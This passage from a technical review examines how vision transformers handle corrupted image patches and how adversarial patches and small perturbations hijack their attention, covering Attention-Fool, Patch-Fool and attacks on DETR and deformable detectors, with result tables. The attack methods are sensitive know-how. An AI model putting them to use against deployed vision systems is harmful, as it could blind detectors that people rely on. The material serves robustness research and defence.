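where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. One way to solve this is to improve the code in repeated steps. Zhou and colleagues show that, under what they call mild assumptions, each step has the same form as self-attention. The keys act as the centres of clusters, the softmax assigns each token partly to each cluster, and the outputs are the updated centres. A stack of attention layers would then repeat the clean-up.

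This shows that attention can filter noise if its matrices have suitable values, but not that training produces those values. The cluster measurements show only a correlation, and they come from inputs of pure noise, not from photographs with a few damaged patches.

The softmax can also hinder filtering. Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, is more accurate than DeiT-small on clean images (81.3% against 79.9%) but less accurate on ImageNet-C (55.4% against 58.1%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that the softmax promotes unimportant tokens when a window contains nothing useful, because it still has to distribute all the weight within that window. They designed a family of models, FAN, that also reweights individual entries of the token vectors. At the small size, this lowered the corruption error from 56.2 to 47.7, with about a quarter more parameters.

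### When a few noisy patches upset the attention

*Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele) found much less stable behaviour. It tested RVT-tiny, a transformer designed for robustness, by changing a random 10% of an image's patches. For one photograph, the model's confidence in the correct class started at 63.8%. Adding noise to those patches at ImageNet-C's highest severity lowered it by 2.5 points, but replacing them with random noise lowered it to 17.3%.

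Guo and colleagues suggest that added noise has little effect because the noisy patches still contain information that the model can connect with neighbouring patches. If so, the model is still using these patches rather than ignoring them. Replaced patches did far more damage, even though they contain nothing useful and the model should therefore discount them.

The attention weights changed as well. In another example, the average cosine similarity between the attention maps for the clean and damaged images was 0.43, where 1 means that the weights have the same proportions. Discounting the noisy patches itself alters the map, but probably not this much, so the weights among the intact patches probably changed too. If the model had simply dropped the noisy patches and shared their weight among the others in proportion, the similarity would have fallen to 0.43 only if those patches had held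 more than 80% of the squared weight. If they had held a tenth, it would still be about 0.95.

When noise replaced a tenth of each image, RVT-tiny's ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.2% to between 60% and 75%, depending on which patches it replaced. DeiT-small's accuracy with half of the patches blacked out was 70%, which is within that range. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that noise in a tenth of an image can do as much harm as blacking out half of it.

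Guo and colleagues' method, RSPC (reducing sensitivity to patch corruptions), trains two networks against each other. A small corruption network chooses 10% of each image's patches to be replaced with random noise. The classifier processes the clean and corrupted images, and an alignment loss measures the distance between its internal features for the two, averaged over the layers. The corruption network learns to choose patches that increase this distance, often key parts of the object such as a dog's eyes. The classifier learns to reduce the distance while still classifying the clean image correctly.

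After this training, the similarity in the example rose from 0.43 to 0.91. Across three sizes each of RVT and FAN, the corruption error on ImageNet-C fell by 1.0 to 1.6 points. It fell by about as much when Guo and colleagues left out the noise corruptions, so the benefit extends beyond the type of corruption used in training. On the base-sized FAN model, selecting patches at random reduced the error by only 0.5 points, compared with 1.6 when the corruption network selected them, so the choice of patches matters. These gains are small compared with the change in the attention maps, so stabilising attention against local noise evidently removes only a small part of the error on fully corrupted images.

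### Too much weight on too few tokens

In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) studied attention when corruption covers the whole image. In the last layer of the base-sized FAN model, nearly all tokens put most of their weight on the same few tokens, a pattern they call token overfocusing. When they added Gaussian noise to the image, the weight moved to a different set of tokens. They found the same pattern in DeiT and RVT. A model that depends on so few tokens has little other information to use if noise changes their keys.

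They propose two remedies. The first, token-aware average pooling (TAP), averages each token with some of its neighbours just before self-attention, so that the token's key does not depend on one patch alone. For each token, a small predictor sets the spacing of those neighbours by weighting four options, one of which leaves the token unchanged.

The attention diversification loss (ADL) instead adds a penalty during training. For each token i, it takes the row of attention weights that the token gives to all others, sets the very small ones to zero, and compares the resulting row Âᵢ with the average row Ā. With N tokens, the penalty for a layer is

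(1/N) Σᵢ cos(Âᵢ, Ā)

which is high when all tokens draw on the same few sources. The total loss is the usual classification loss plus the average of this penalty over all layers.

Both of Guo and colleagues' studies used the same base-sized FAN model, so their results are easy to compare:

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.9% | 46.1 |
| RSPC | 84.2% | 44.5 |
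| TAP | 84.3% | 44.9 |
| ADL | 84.0% | 44.4 |
| TAP and ADL | 84.3% | 43.7 |

TAP and ADL together also lowered the error of DeiT-base from 48.5 to 46.6 and of Swin-base from 54.4 to 51.9. The gains depend strongly on the type of corruption. For the FAN model, average error fell by 5.3 points on the three noise corruptions but by only 1.5 on the four blur corruptions, and error rose slightly on elastic distortion.

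The attention maps also became much more stable, partly because ADL leads tokens to put much of their attention weight on themselves, which they can do whatever the image contains. Such a map will look similar before and after corruption even if the tokens have changed. The lower error on ImageNet-C is therefore better evidence for these methods than the stable maps.

### What the intact patches contribute

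Discounting damaged patches helps only if the intact ones supply good evidence. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, tested this by cutting images into squares and shuffling them, rotating each square separately, or covering the centre with patches from the border. People can rarely recognise the results. A vision transformer still classified 57.8% of the images correctly with shuffled squares of 32 by 32 pixels. With squares of 24 pixels, which do not line up with its grid, it classified 32.9% correctly, compared with 9.2% for a similar convolutional network.

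This suggests another explanation for the occlusion results. A model that can recognise an object from its pieces in any order may still recognise it when many are missing, whether or not it gives the missing pieces less weight.

Such evidence is useful on ordinary images but less reliable on artistic ones. A model that Qin and colleagues trained only on shuffled images reached 79.1% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, 5 points below a normally trained model. The gap was 17 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet's classes.

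Their remedy, patch-based negative augmentation, uses the scrambled images as examples of what should not count as evidence. One version trains the model to assign equal probability to every class when given a scrambled image. Another trains it to make different predictions for the scrambled image than for the original. The best version raised a standard model's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 50.8% to 52.4%. A model pretrained on about 14 million images improved from 67.2% to 68.0%. When training also included other augmentations, the benefit grew from 0.7 points at the mildest corruption severity to almost 2 points at the higher ones.

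Qin and colleagues also show two images that the standard model misclassified even though its attention was on the object. It classified a cartoon axolotl as a goldfish, apparently because of its colour, and a starfish as an ocarina. A model can therefore attend only to relevant patches and still misinterpret them.

### Newer vision transformers

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 100 million parameters, trained to classify ImageNet. Many newer vision transformers are general-purpose encoders, trained on far larger datasets to turn an image into a vector that other systems can use. Recent studies corrupt the whole image and measure the effect on that vector or on accuracy, so they test general robustness rather than whether attention discounts individual corrupted patches.

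*DINOv3* (2025) describes an encoder with 7 billion parameters that learned from images without labels. With a simple classifier trained on its final class token, the encoder was more robust on ImageNet-C than the other leading encoders in the comparison, although two of them, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, were 0.7 to 0.9 points more accurate on clean validation images.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six somewhat older encoders from two families: OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. They made several versions of each photograph with different strengths of a perturbation such as JPEG compression, fog or blur, and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing the vectors of all the versions. A radius of 0 means that the perturbation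 does not change the vectors, and 1 is the worst possible result.

By this measure they judged the encoders "generally non-robust". Frosted-glass blur cut the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. However, CLIP's vision transformers had smaller radii than its ResNets of similar size for all nine perturbations on all three datasets. The transformers' advantage on natural damage therefore also appears in models trained on captions instead of ImageNet labels.

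Other measurements of DINOv2 look more favourable. In a test on 100 images, *Align & Invert* (2025) reports that the features of individual patches stayed close to the originals under blur and reduced resolution. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025), a benchmark for matching points between photographs in adverse conditions, gives DINOv2 a relative robustness of 92.25% and the image generator Stable Diffusion 88.00%. These results need not conflict with Liu and colleagues' conclusion, because average similarity across patches can stay high while the vector for the whole image moves, and the radius of a ball depends on the most extreme versions of an image.

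The type of corruption still matters in these larger models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a test of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues, in which the image encoder's architecture strongly affected sensitivity to blur. It also cites Bao and colleagues, who found that CLIP's vectors for different images become more alike as corruption gets more severe, both within and between classes.

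## How one patch can draw attention from the whole image

Random noise shifts a patch's key unpredictably, so the patch may gain or lose attention weight, but an attacker who knows the model can choose the direction of the shift. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that in trained vision transformers, moving a key in one particular direction often raises its score with nearly every query. A single patch whose key moves that way can take most of the attention weight from the rest of the image.

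### One key among the queries

Each head computes its queries and keys from the same tokens, but with different matrices, so the two sets of vectors can be far apart. In the heads that Lovisotto and colleagues plotted, the queries formed one cluster and the keys another. They chose heads where the attack had changed the attention a lot, so the pattern may not hold in every head.

A small example shows why separate clusters help an attacker. Suppose three queries are (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1), and three keys are (−2, 1), (−2, 0) and (−2, −1). Without the division by √d, the middle key scores −8 with every query, and its attention weight is between 0.24 and 0.33. Suppose the attacker then moves that key to (0, 0), a third of the way towards the queries. Its score rises to 0 with every query, while the other keys still score between −7 and −9, so its weight rises above 0.99 for all three queries.

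This works because all the queries lie in the same direction from the keys. If one query were at (4, 0) and another at (−4, 0), moving a key to the right would raise its score with the first query and lower its score with the second by the same amount.

Once a token holds nearly all the weight, the head's output is nearly equal to that token's value, which the attacker's pixels also determine.

### A controlled test

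Lovisotto and colleagues tested this idea on artificial tokens, whose entries were random numbers with mean μ and variance 1. They multiplied each token by −w to get its query and by w to get its key, which puts the queries and keys in clusters on opposite sides of zero unless μ is zero. The attacker could change only the first token, and each of its entries by at most ε. The attack succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave the first key a weight of 0.99 or more. This goal is demanding because, with 197 tokens and equal scores for the other 196, the first key's score would have to be almost 10 higher than theirs.

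The smallest ε that was enough was lower when the projection weights were larger (a higher w), when the vectors had more entries, and when the inputs were further off-centre (a μ further from zero).

All three conditions follow from a short calculation. Lowering every entry of the first token by ε raises its key's score with a given query by

w² · ε · (μ√d + g)

where d is the number of entries and g is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 that differs from query to query. If d is 64 and μ is 1, the bracket is 8 + g, so the score rises with practically every query. If μ is 0, only g remains. The score then rises with about half of the queries and falls with the others, and this change cannot win over 95% of them.

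The test shows that dot-product attention can have this weakness, but its attacker has an easier task than a real one because it can edit a token directly. A real attacker edits pixels, and the effect of those edits on attention depends on the matrices the model has learned.

### What training does to the projections

Trained models seem to meet all three conditions. Their vectors are long, usually 64 entries per head. Their tokens are generally off-centre, because the normalisation step before self-attention includes a learned shift, and many models also add separate learned constants to the queries and keys.

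To check the size of the projection weights, Lovisotto and colleagues multiplied each layer's query matrix by its transposed key matrix and computed the product's largest singular value. This value is the largest factor by which the product can stretch a token before the token is compared with another. The larger it is, the more a small change in a token can change its attention scores.

| Layer | ViT-B or DeiT-B before training | ViT-B trained | DeiT-B trained |
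|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 60.96 | 175.28 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 22.67 | 65.86 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.76 | 54.19 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 5.88 | 44.95 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 4.91 | 29.36 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.83 | 28.72 |

Training increased the value in ViT-B's first layer about 76-fold. Some increase is unavoidable, because with tiny projection weights the model would give all tokens nearly equal attention and could not focus on particular ones.

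However, the singular values don't predict which model is easier to fool. DeiT-B has the larger value in all six layers, yet it withstood the attacks described below much better than ViT-B. A large singular value means that some direction strongly affects the scores, but an attacker may not be able to push a token in that direction by changing the pixels of one patch.

### Why a plain attack can miss the weakness

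The usual attack follows the gradient of the classification loss. With X for the tokens and A for the attention weights, a head's output is A X W_V, where W_V is the value matrix. A small change in the tokens changes this output by

(change in A) · X · W_V + A · (change in X) · W_V

The left-hand term is the effect through the attention weights, and the right-hand term is the effect through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two for ViT, DeiT and a detector, and found that the effect through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller. An attack that follows the gradient will therefore mostly change the patch's values and hardly change how much attention the patch receives.

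The softmax explains the imbalance. If a token has attention weight a, a small rise in its score raises the weight by about a(1 − a) times that rise, which is almost nothing when a is close to 0 or 1. For example, if a patch has a weight of 0.0001, raising its score by 0.1 adds only about 0.00001 to the weight. The gradient is therefore tiny, but it describes only the effect of very small changes. Raising the score by 12 would bring the weight to 0.94.

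The factor of 20 is a median over tokens and heads, and it mostly describes the earlier layers. The imbalance was much weaker near the output. In the last layer of the two smallest ViT models, the effect through the weights was almost half as large as the effect through the values.

### Raising the weight or raising the score

Two groups independently added a term to the attacker's objective that rewards attention to the patch. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu and colleagues add up the patch's attention weights after the softmax. Lovisotto and colleagues call their own attack Attention-Fool, and it uses the attention scores before the softmax. For one head, with p for the patch's token and j running over all n queries, the two terms are

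Patch-Fool: Σⱼ Aⱼₚ

Attention-Fool: (1/n) Σⱼ Bⱼₚ

where A is the attention weight and B is the attention score. Both attacks also keep the ordinary classification loss.

The softmax multiplies the gradient of the Patch-Fool term by a(1 − a), where a is the patch's attention weight. If a patch starts with almost no weight, the gradient is close to zero and gives the attack little information about how to increase it. The Attention-Fool term avoids this problem because raising the score by 1 changes the term by the same amount whatever the current weight is.

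Lovisotto and colleagues combine the heads and layers with a smooth maximum, which favours a large effect in a few heads over a slight effect in all of them. They also rescale the queries and keys so that heads with long vectors don't dominate the sum. Without this rescaling, the added term made the attack far weaker than the plain attack. A second version of the term uses only the class token's query.

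Patch-Fool's results suggest that its attention term adds little to the attack. On DeiT-B, one adversarial patch reduced robust accuracy to 22.1% without the term. Adding the term left robust accuracy at 63.5%, because the attack's two goals conflicted. When Fu and colleagues removed the conflicting part of the gradient, robust accuracy fell to 19.0%, about three points lower than without the term. Placing the patch where the model's attention was highest, instead of at random, lowered robust accuracy by a similar amount.

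### How much the attention term adds

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images by placing one 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top left corner of each, using 250 search steps. The table shows robust accuracy in percent. "Momentum" means that each step keeps part of the direction of the previous steps. The models marked 384 take larger images, so the patch covers 0.17% of the image instead of 0.5%.

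| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ViT-B 384 | DeiT-tiny | DeiT-B | DeiT-B 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Plain loss | 55.1 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 36.0 | 58.8 |
| Plain loss, all-token attention term | – | 5.0 | 18.0 | 13.1 | 35.5 | 55.1 |
| Plain loss, class-token attention term | – | 2.6 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 33.7 | 57.2 |
| Momentum | 49.0 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 16.8 | 41.7 |
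| Momentum, class-token attention term | – | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 40.6 |

With the plain loss, the class-token term cuts ViT-B's robust accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%, but lowers DeiT-B's only from 36.0% to 33.7%.

Adding momentum alone lowers ViT-B's robust accuracy about as much as adding the attention term alone, and lowers DeiT-B's far more, although momentum uses no information about attention. A better search using the ordinary loss can therefore find much of what the plain attack missed. Adding the attention term to momentum strengthens the attack further, most clearly on the larger ViT-B, where it lowers robust accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%.

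The same experiment tested Patch-Fool's loss with momentum, but without Patch-Fool's method of choosing the patch's position. This attack left ViT-B at 17.5% and DeiT-B at 52.9%, so it was weaker than momentum with no attention term. This supports the argument that the softmax makes attention weights a poor target. A random search without gradients was weaker still against ViT-B, leaving it at 49.8%.

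All the transformers were less robust than ResNet-50 with the patch in a corner, but that is where a patch harms a ResNet least. With the patch in the centre, the attack with momentum reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 31.1%, below the 42.3% of the larger DeiT-B. The models also differ in size and training, so these results are better evidence about the attacks than about the architectures.

Drawing attention to the patch was less useful when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer. With the plain loss, adding either attention term lowered the attack's success rate on ViT-B from 30% to about 20%. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the two parts of the objective need a different balance in this case. A patch that takes over the attention may also easily keep the model from giving the right answer, but still need the right value to produce a chosen one.

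### Dense and strong changes

An attacker has to change a patch's token a lot to move its key far. The first layer computes the token from the patch's pixels by multiplication and addition, so the largest possible change to the token shrinks in proportion to the allowed change per pixel. It also shrinks when fewer pixels can change. Two variants of Patch-Fool tested these two limits separately.

Sparse Patch-Fool limits the number of pixels that the attacker may change. The next table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, when the changes are within a single patch.

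| Share of the patch's pixels changed | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 69.0 | 57.0 |
| about 20% | 59.7 | 49.0 |
| about 59% | 26.8 | 30.7 |
| about 78% | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| about 98% | 7.9 | 24.0 |

DeiT-small is more robust than ResNet-50 when the changes within a patch are sparse, but less robust when they fill most of the patch. Spreading the same number of changed pixels over more patches also makes DeiT-small the more robust model. When the attacker changed 0.5% of the image's pixels, all in one patch, DeiT-small had 7.9% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 24.0%. When the attacker could change the same number of pixels anywhere in the image, DeiT-small had 3.6% accuracy and ResNet-50 had only 0.2%.

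Mild Patch-Fool instead limits how far each pixel value may move on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Largest change per pixel | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| 16 | 60.6 | 43.7 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 35.2 |
| 64 | 30.8 | 29.2 |
| 128 | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| no limit | 6.3 | 24.0 |

ResNet-50 and DeiT-small switch order somewhere between 64 and 128. Beyond that point, ResNet-50 hardly gets worse, while DeiT-small loses more than half of its remaining accuracy. Fu and colleagues conclude that which architecture does worse depends largely on the density and strength of the perturbation.

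This fits the idea that a patch must move its key far enough to receive most of the softmax weight, but the crossing point may not apply to other models. In the matched comparison by Gu and colleagues, DeiT-small was slightly more vulnerable than ResNet-50 to changes of up to 8. Fu and colleagues used the official pretrained versions and placed each patch where it was likely to do the most damage. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

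### Traces of the patch inside the network

If adversarial patches attract attention, they should also stand out on gradient maps, which show how sensitive a class score is to each pixel. Gu and colleagues calculated what share of the map's total sensitivity lay inside the patch, and how often the most sensitive pixel in the image did. These are the results for the correct class and a 16-by-16-pixel patch, which covers 0.51% of the image.

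| Model | Patch's share of the gradient map | Most sensitive pixel inside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.42% | 0.17% |
| DeiT-small | 1.98% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| DeiT-tiny | 1.04% | 3.67% |

The patch's share is slightly smaller than its area on ResNet-50 but almost four times its area on DeiT-small. The shares are a little higher for the class the model wrongly predicted, at 0.55% for ResNet-50 and 2.21% for DeiT-small.

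Gu and colleagues conclude that the patch misleads DeiT by attracting its attention, and their rollout maps also show weight moving to the patch. The difference between the architectures is clear, but 98% of DeiT-small's sensitivity still lies outside the patch. That figure may understate the patch's influence, because a gradient map can miss a patch that dominates the softmax. When a token already holds nearly all of the attention weight, small changes to its score have little effect.

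An adversarial patch can change the prediction without dominating every layer. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, observed that as attention updates the tokens, adversarial patches become active in only a few layers and are "lazy" in the others. They used this observation to build a detector for these patches.

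Lovisotto and colleagues found something similar when they applied the attention term to one layer at a time. On ViT-B, targeting only the first layer reduced robust accuracy to 0%, while targeting only the second left it at 39.1%. On DeiT-tiny, the first layer was the least useful target and the sixth was among the best. They also found that some attacks succeeded while barely changing attention in the last layer, so a map of that layer can look normal even though the patch has already altered the other tokens.

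Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied universal patches, which work on many images, and pointed to an effect in the early layers. The patches usually give their tokens vectors with a very large norm (length), and these long vectors attract abnormal attention. The effect may last because what the residual connection adds changes a very long vector relatively little.

### From classifiers to detectors

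An object detector has to find every object in a photograph, so a patch that draws attention from the whole image could hide objects far from it. DETR (detection transformer) first runs a ResNet over the photograph and uses each cell of the resulting grid as a token. An encoder made of self-attention layers mixes these tokens, and a second stack of layers, the decoder, produces boxes and labels. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and outlines them more accurately.

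Lovisotto and colleagues attacked four versions of DETR on 100 images. They placed a 64-by-64-pixel patch, covering less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner and aimed the attention term at a single token in the first encoder layer. Their scores exclude boxes that mostly overlapped the patch and so reflect damage elsewhere in the image.

| DETR version | No attack | Plain loss | Plain loss and attention term | Attention term only |
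|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 29.5 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 10.2 |

The attention term matters much more here than for DeiT. With ResNet-101, the attention term alone caused nearly all the damage, even though it contains no information about which objects are present or what the detector predicts.

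They also tested whether the damage passed through the one token they had targeted, by running DETR on the attacked image with that token replaced by its counterpart from the clean image. For the ResNet-101 version, the replacement raised the score from 2.07 to 48.9. After an attack with the plain loss, it raised the score only from 31.8 to 33.4, so most of the damage did not depend on that token.

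Replacing the token with a clean one and measuring the result gives better evidence than an attention map, because it changes the suspected cause. But this replaces both the token's key and its value, so it doesn't separate the effect of the token's attention weight from the effect of its content. Replacing only the key would have separated them.

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack of this kind that places a patch on an object and redirects attention in the decoder as well as the encoder.

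### Attention without competing keys

Many newer detectors use deformable attention. Each token uses its own features to predict a few positions to read from, for example four, and a weight for each. Queries aren't compared with keys, so moving one key towards the queries has no direct effect.

In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) confirmed that an attack modelled mainly on the older Attention-Fool had little effect on Deformable DETR, even with larger patches. They then attacked the predicted positions, which they call pointers. In their most effective version, one patch redirects other tokens' pointers towards a second patch, which contains the pixels that cause the error.

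With patches covering less than 1% of the image, this attack reduced average precision to 0% on COCO, a standard object-detection dataset. It also worked on a system that combines seven camera views to locate people, where patches covering 0.1% of the total view reduced the detection score to 0%. The attack succeeded even when the attacker had access to only some of the cameras. Attacks on the pointers alone, with no information about the detector's loss, also worked but needed larger patches.

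The evaluation used only 40 frames per dataset, so the exact zeros are less certain than the overall result. Models with more attention layers were also harder to attack. Still, deformable attention evidently removes one way of capturing attention but leaves another, because an attacker can influence which locations tokens attend to instead of which key receives the most weight.

### Corrupting attention without a patch

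Jayasundara and colleagues attack attention without using a patch. They change every pixel of the image by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and their objective depends only on the attention of tokens that lie on detected objects, not on the detector's final output. They tried four kinds of disruption: spreading the attention evenly, reversing its ranking, shuffling it at random, and moving its peak to the position that had received the least attention.

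| Disruption | DETR, ResNet-50 | DINO, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise of the same size | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Spread evenly | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Ranking reversed | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak moved | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Shuffled | 2.58 | 9.22 |

The scores are mAP on COCO's 5,000 validation images. DINO here is a detector with deformable attention, unrelated to the DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders. The best earlier attack under the same limits, which targets the detection loss, reduced DETR's score to 4.1 and DINO's to 7.3.

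The experiment also repeated the comparison between attention scores, taken before the softmax, and attention weights, taken after it. Spreading DETR's attention evenly brought the detector down to 0.97 when the objective used the scores, but only to 7.96 when it used the weights. Targeting scores has therefore worked better in two separate studies, one on classifiers and one on a detector.

Uniform attention harmed DETR as much as attention in the wrong place. A detector can therefore fail when all tokens get equal weight, not only when one patch captures all the attention.

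Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself, but their random-noise control does not fully support this. It shows that the perturbation must be optimised to do the damage, but not that it must target attention. The changed pixels also pass through the convolutional backbone and alter the tokens' values, so optimising a perturbation for equally long against another part of the encoder might do similar damage. Adding that as a control would show how much of the effect is specific to attention.

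The attack also worked on much larger models, although less completely. A DINO model with more than a billion parameters fell from 62.1 to 11.56. Perturbations made for DETR reduced a DINO model with a ResNet-50 backbone from 49.2 to 12.19 without access to its weights. However, *Attention Hijacking* (2026), which applies an attention attack to models that answer questions about images, reports that its perturbations worked across different questions but transferred poorly between models.

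## Is attention the cause? Evidence from other architectures and training

An adversarial patch draws attention in DeiT, but that alone does not prove that the attention causes the error. Gu and colleagues argue that it does, citing attention maps and attacks on networks that have no self-attention or that restrict it. Other results support part of this argument but also show that patch position and training can change which architecture looks more robust.

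### Networks with less attention, or none

Gu and colleagues trained several more networks in the same setting and attacked them with adversarial patches. MLP-Mixer, which has no self-attention, had a fooling rate of 31.36%, close to ResNet-50's 30.6% and about half of DeiT-small's 61.5%. Swin, which computes attention within small windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. LeViT, which puts convolutional layers before its attention layers, came between the convolutional networks and the vision transformers.

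Each of these networks also differs from DeiT in other ways.

| Network | What it shares with DeiT | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | 16-by-16-pixel patches; every patch can affect every other from the first layer | No class token or position embeddings |
| Swin | Softmax attention between tokens | 4-by-4-pixel patches; tokens merge between stages; no class token |
| LeViT | Softmax attention across the whole image | Convolutions build the tokens; the grid shrinks between stages; no class token |

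MLP-Mixer comes closest to a controlled test of attention. It mixes information between patches with a small feed-forward network, so it has no softmax through which one patch can take weight from the others. If DeiT's weakness came only from its patch grid, or only from the global mixing of patches, MLP-Mixer should be about as easy to fool. However, MLP-Mixer averages its final tokens instead of using a class token, and an average over 196 tokens may be harder for an attacker to shift than a single token. The tested model was also the base size, which has 59 million parameters, compared with 22 million for DeiT-small. Testing a DeiT that averages its final tokens would show how much the class token matters.

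Swin uses softmax attention but restricts it to local windows. The first windows cover only 28 by 28 pixels, and a patch's influence spreads gradually as the windows shift and the tokens merge. Gu and colleagues conjecture that this prevents a single patch from manipulating attention. Alternatively, the slow spread itself may protect Swin, regardless of how the model mixes information across the image, as it may in a ResNet. Together with the MLP-Mixer result, this suggests that attention is a weakness mainly when it can reach the whole image at once.

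LeViT provides weaker evidence about the cause. Its convolutions mix each patch with the surrounding pixels before any tokens form, so the attacker does not fully control any token. Moving the adversarial patch off DeiT-small's grid has a similar effect and lowered the fooling rate to 47.9%. LeViT might therefore be harder to fool than DeiT even if its attention were just as easy to capture.

These comparisons cover only adversarial patches. Gu and colleagues did not report how robust MLP-Mixer is to naturally corrupted patches, so they have no similar evidence that attention causes DeiT's robustness to them.

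### Damage through the weights or through the values

An adversarial patch can do damage by gaining attention weight (the attention route) or by changing the content that other tokens receive from it (the value route).

The patches in the main comparison came from an ordinary attack on the classification loss, and the gradient of that loss acts mostly through the values. The extra attention on those patches might therefore be partly a side effect of changing the values. The network computes a patch's key and value from the same token, so an attack that changes the value a lot will probably change the key as well.

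The gradient describes the effect of one tiny step, and an attack takes many, so it does not establish whether attention is the cause. Lovisotto and colleagues noticed that patches tended to be more effective on models where more of the gradient passed through the attention weights. In the last layer, the effect through the weights was 25% as large as the effect through the values for ViT-B and 10% for DeiT-B, and the ordinary attack was more effective on ViT-B. The smallest models show the same pattern, with 44% for ViT-tiny and 21% for DeiT-tiny, and robust accuracies of 0.1% and 19.8%. One would expect this if the attention route matters, but ViT and DeiT also differ in their training.

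The DETR experiment is better evidence that the attack works through attention. The objective based on attention alone caused nearly all the damage in the version with a ResNet-101 backbone, but its effect was less consistent elsewhere. With a smaller patch of 48 by 48 pixels, the attention objective reduced the ResNet-101 version's score from 54.4 to 12.9, while the ordinary loss reduced it only to 37.9. In the ResNet-50 version, both objectives reduced the score from 53 to about 42. With a finer token grid, the attention objective was weaker than the ordinary loss, reducing the score to 32.6 compared with 27.7.

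Capturing attention can therefore be enough to disable a detector, but not in every model. DETR may also be unusually easy to attack. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that its first attention layer is fragile because the convolutional backbone produces large activations. The result does not show that ordinary patches fool DeiT by capturing attention.

### Where the comparison places the patch

Lovisotto and colleagues repeated their corner-patch test with the patch in the centre of the image, where a ResNet is especially vulnerable. The table shows robust accuracy in percent.

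| Attack | Patch position | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | Corner | 55.1 | 13.5 | 36.0 |
| Ordinary loss | Centre | 41.5 | 14.5 | 44.2 |
| With momentum | Corner | 49.0 | 3.1 | 16.8 |
| With momentum | Centre | 31.1 | 2.4 | 20.9 |

When the attack uses the ordinary loss without momentum, moving the patch to the centre makes ResNet-50 slightly less robust than DeiT-B. When the attack uses momentum, ResNet-50 remains more robust, but moving the patch reduces its lead from 32 points to 10. Adding the class-token attention term to the attack with momentum lowers DeiT-B's accuracy to 11.7% and widens the gap again to 19 points.

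Corner placement can therefore exaggerate the difference between the architectures, but it cannot explain Gu and colleagues' result, because they averaged over all 196 positions and DeiT-small was also more vulnerable when the patch was in the centre.

### The claim that transformers are more robust in general

Some early studies reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) reported in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that vision transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks and MLP-Mixer. The researchers let the attacker change every pixel slightly and used AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. The table lists some of the robust accuracies in percent, along with the largest change allowed to each pixel, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

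| Model | Change up to 0.001 | Change up to 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.8 | 5.4 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 34.5 | 3.8 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet front end | 27.7 | 0.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 variant | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| Swin-S | 7.9 | 0.1 |

On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step, so saving the image in an ordinary file would round it away. At 0.01, about two and a half steps, robust accuracy was practically zero for every model.

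The models also rank quite differently against faint changes across the whole image than against adversarial patches. MLP-Mixer is close to the vision transformers on faint changes, although one adversarial patch fools it about as often as it fools a ResNet. Swin does worst on faint changes but resists a single patch well. Robustness to faint changes everywhere evidently predicts little about robustness to a strong change in one place.

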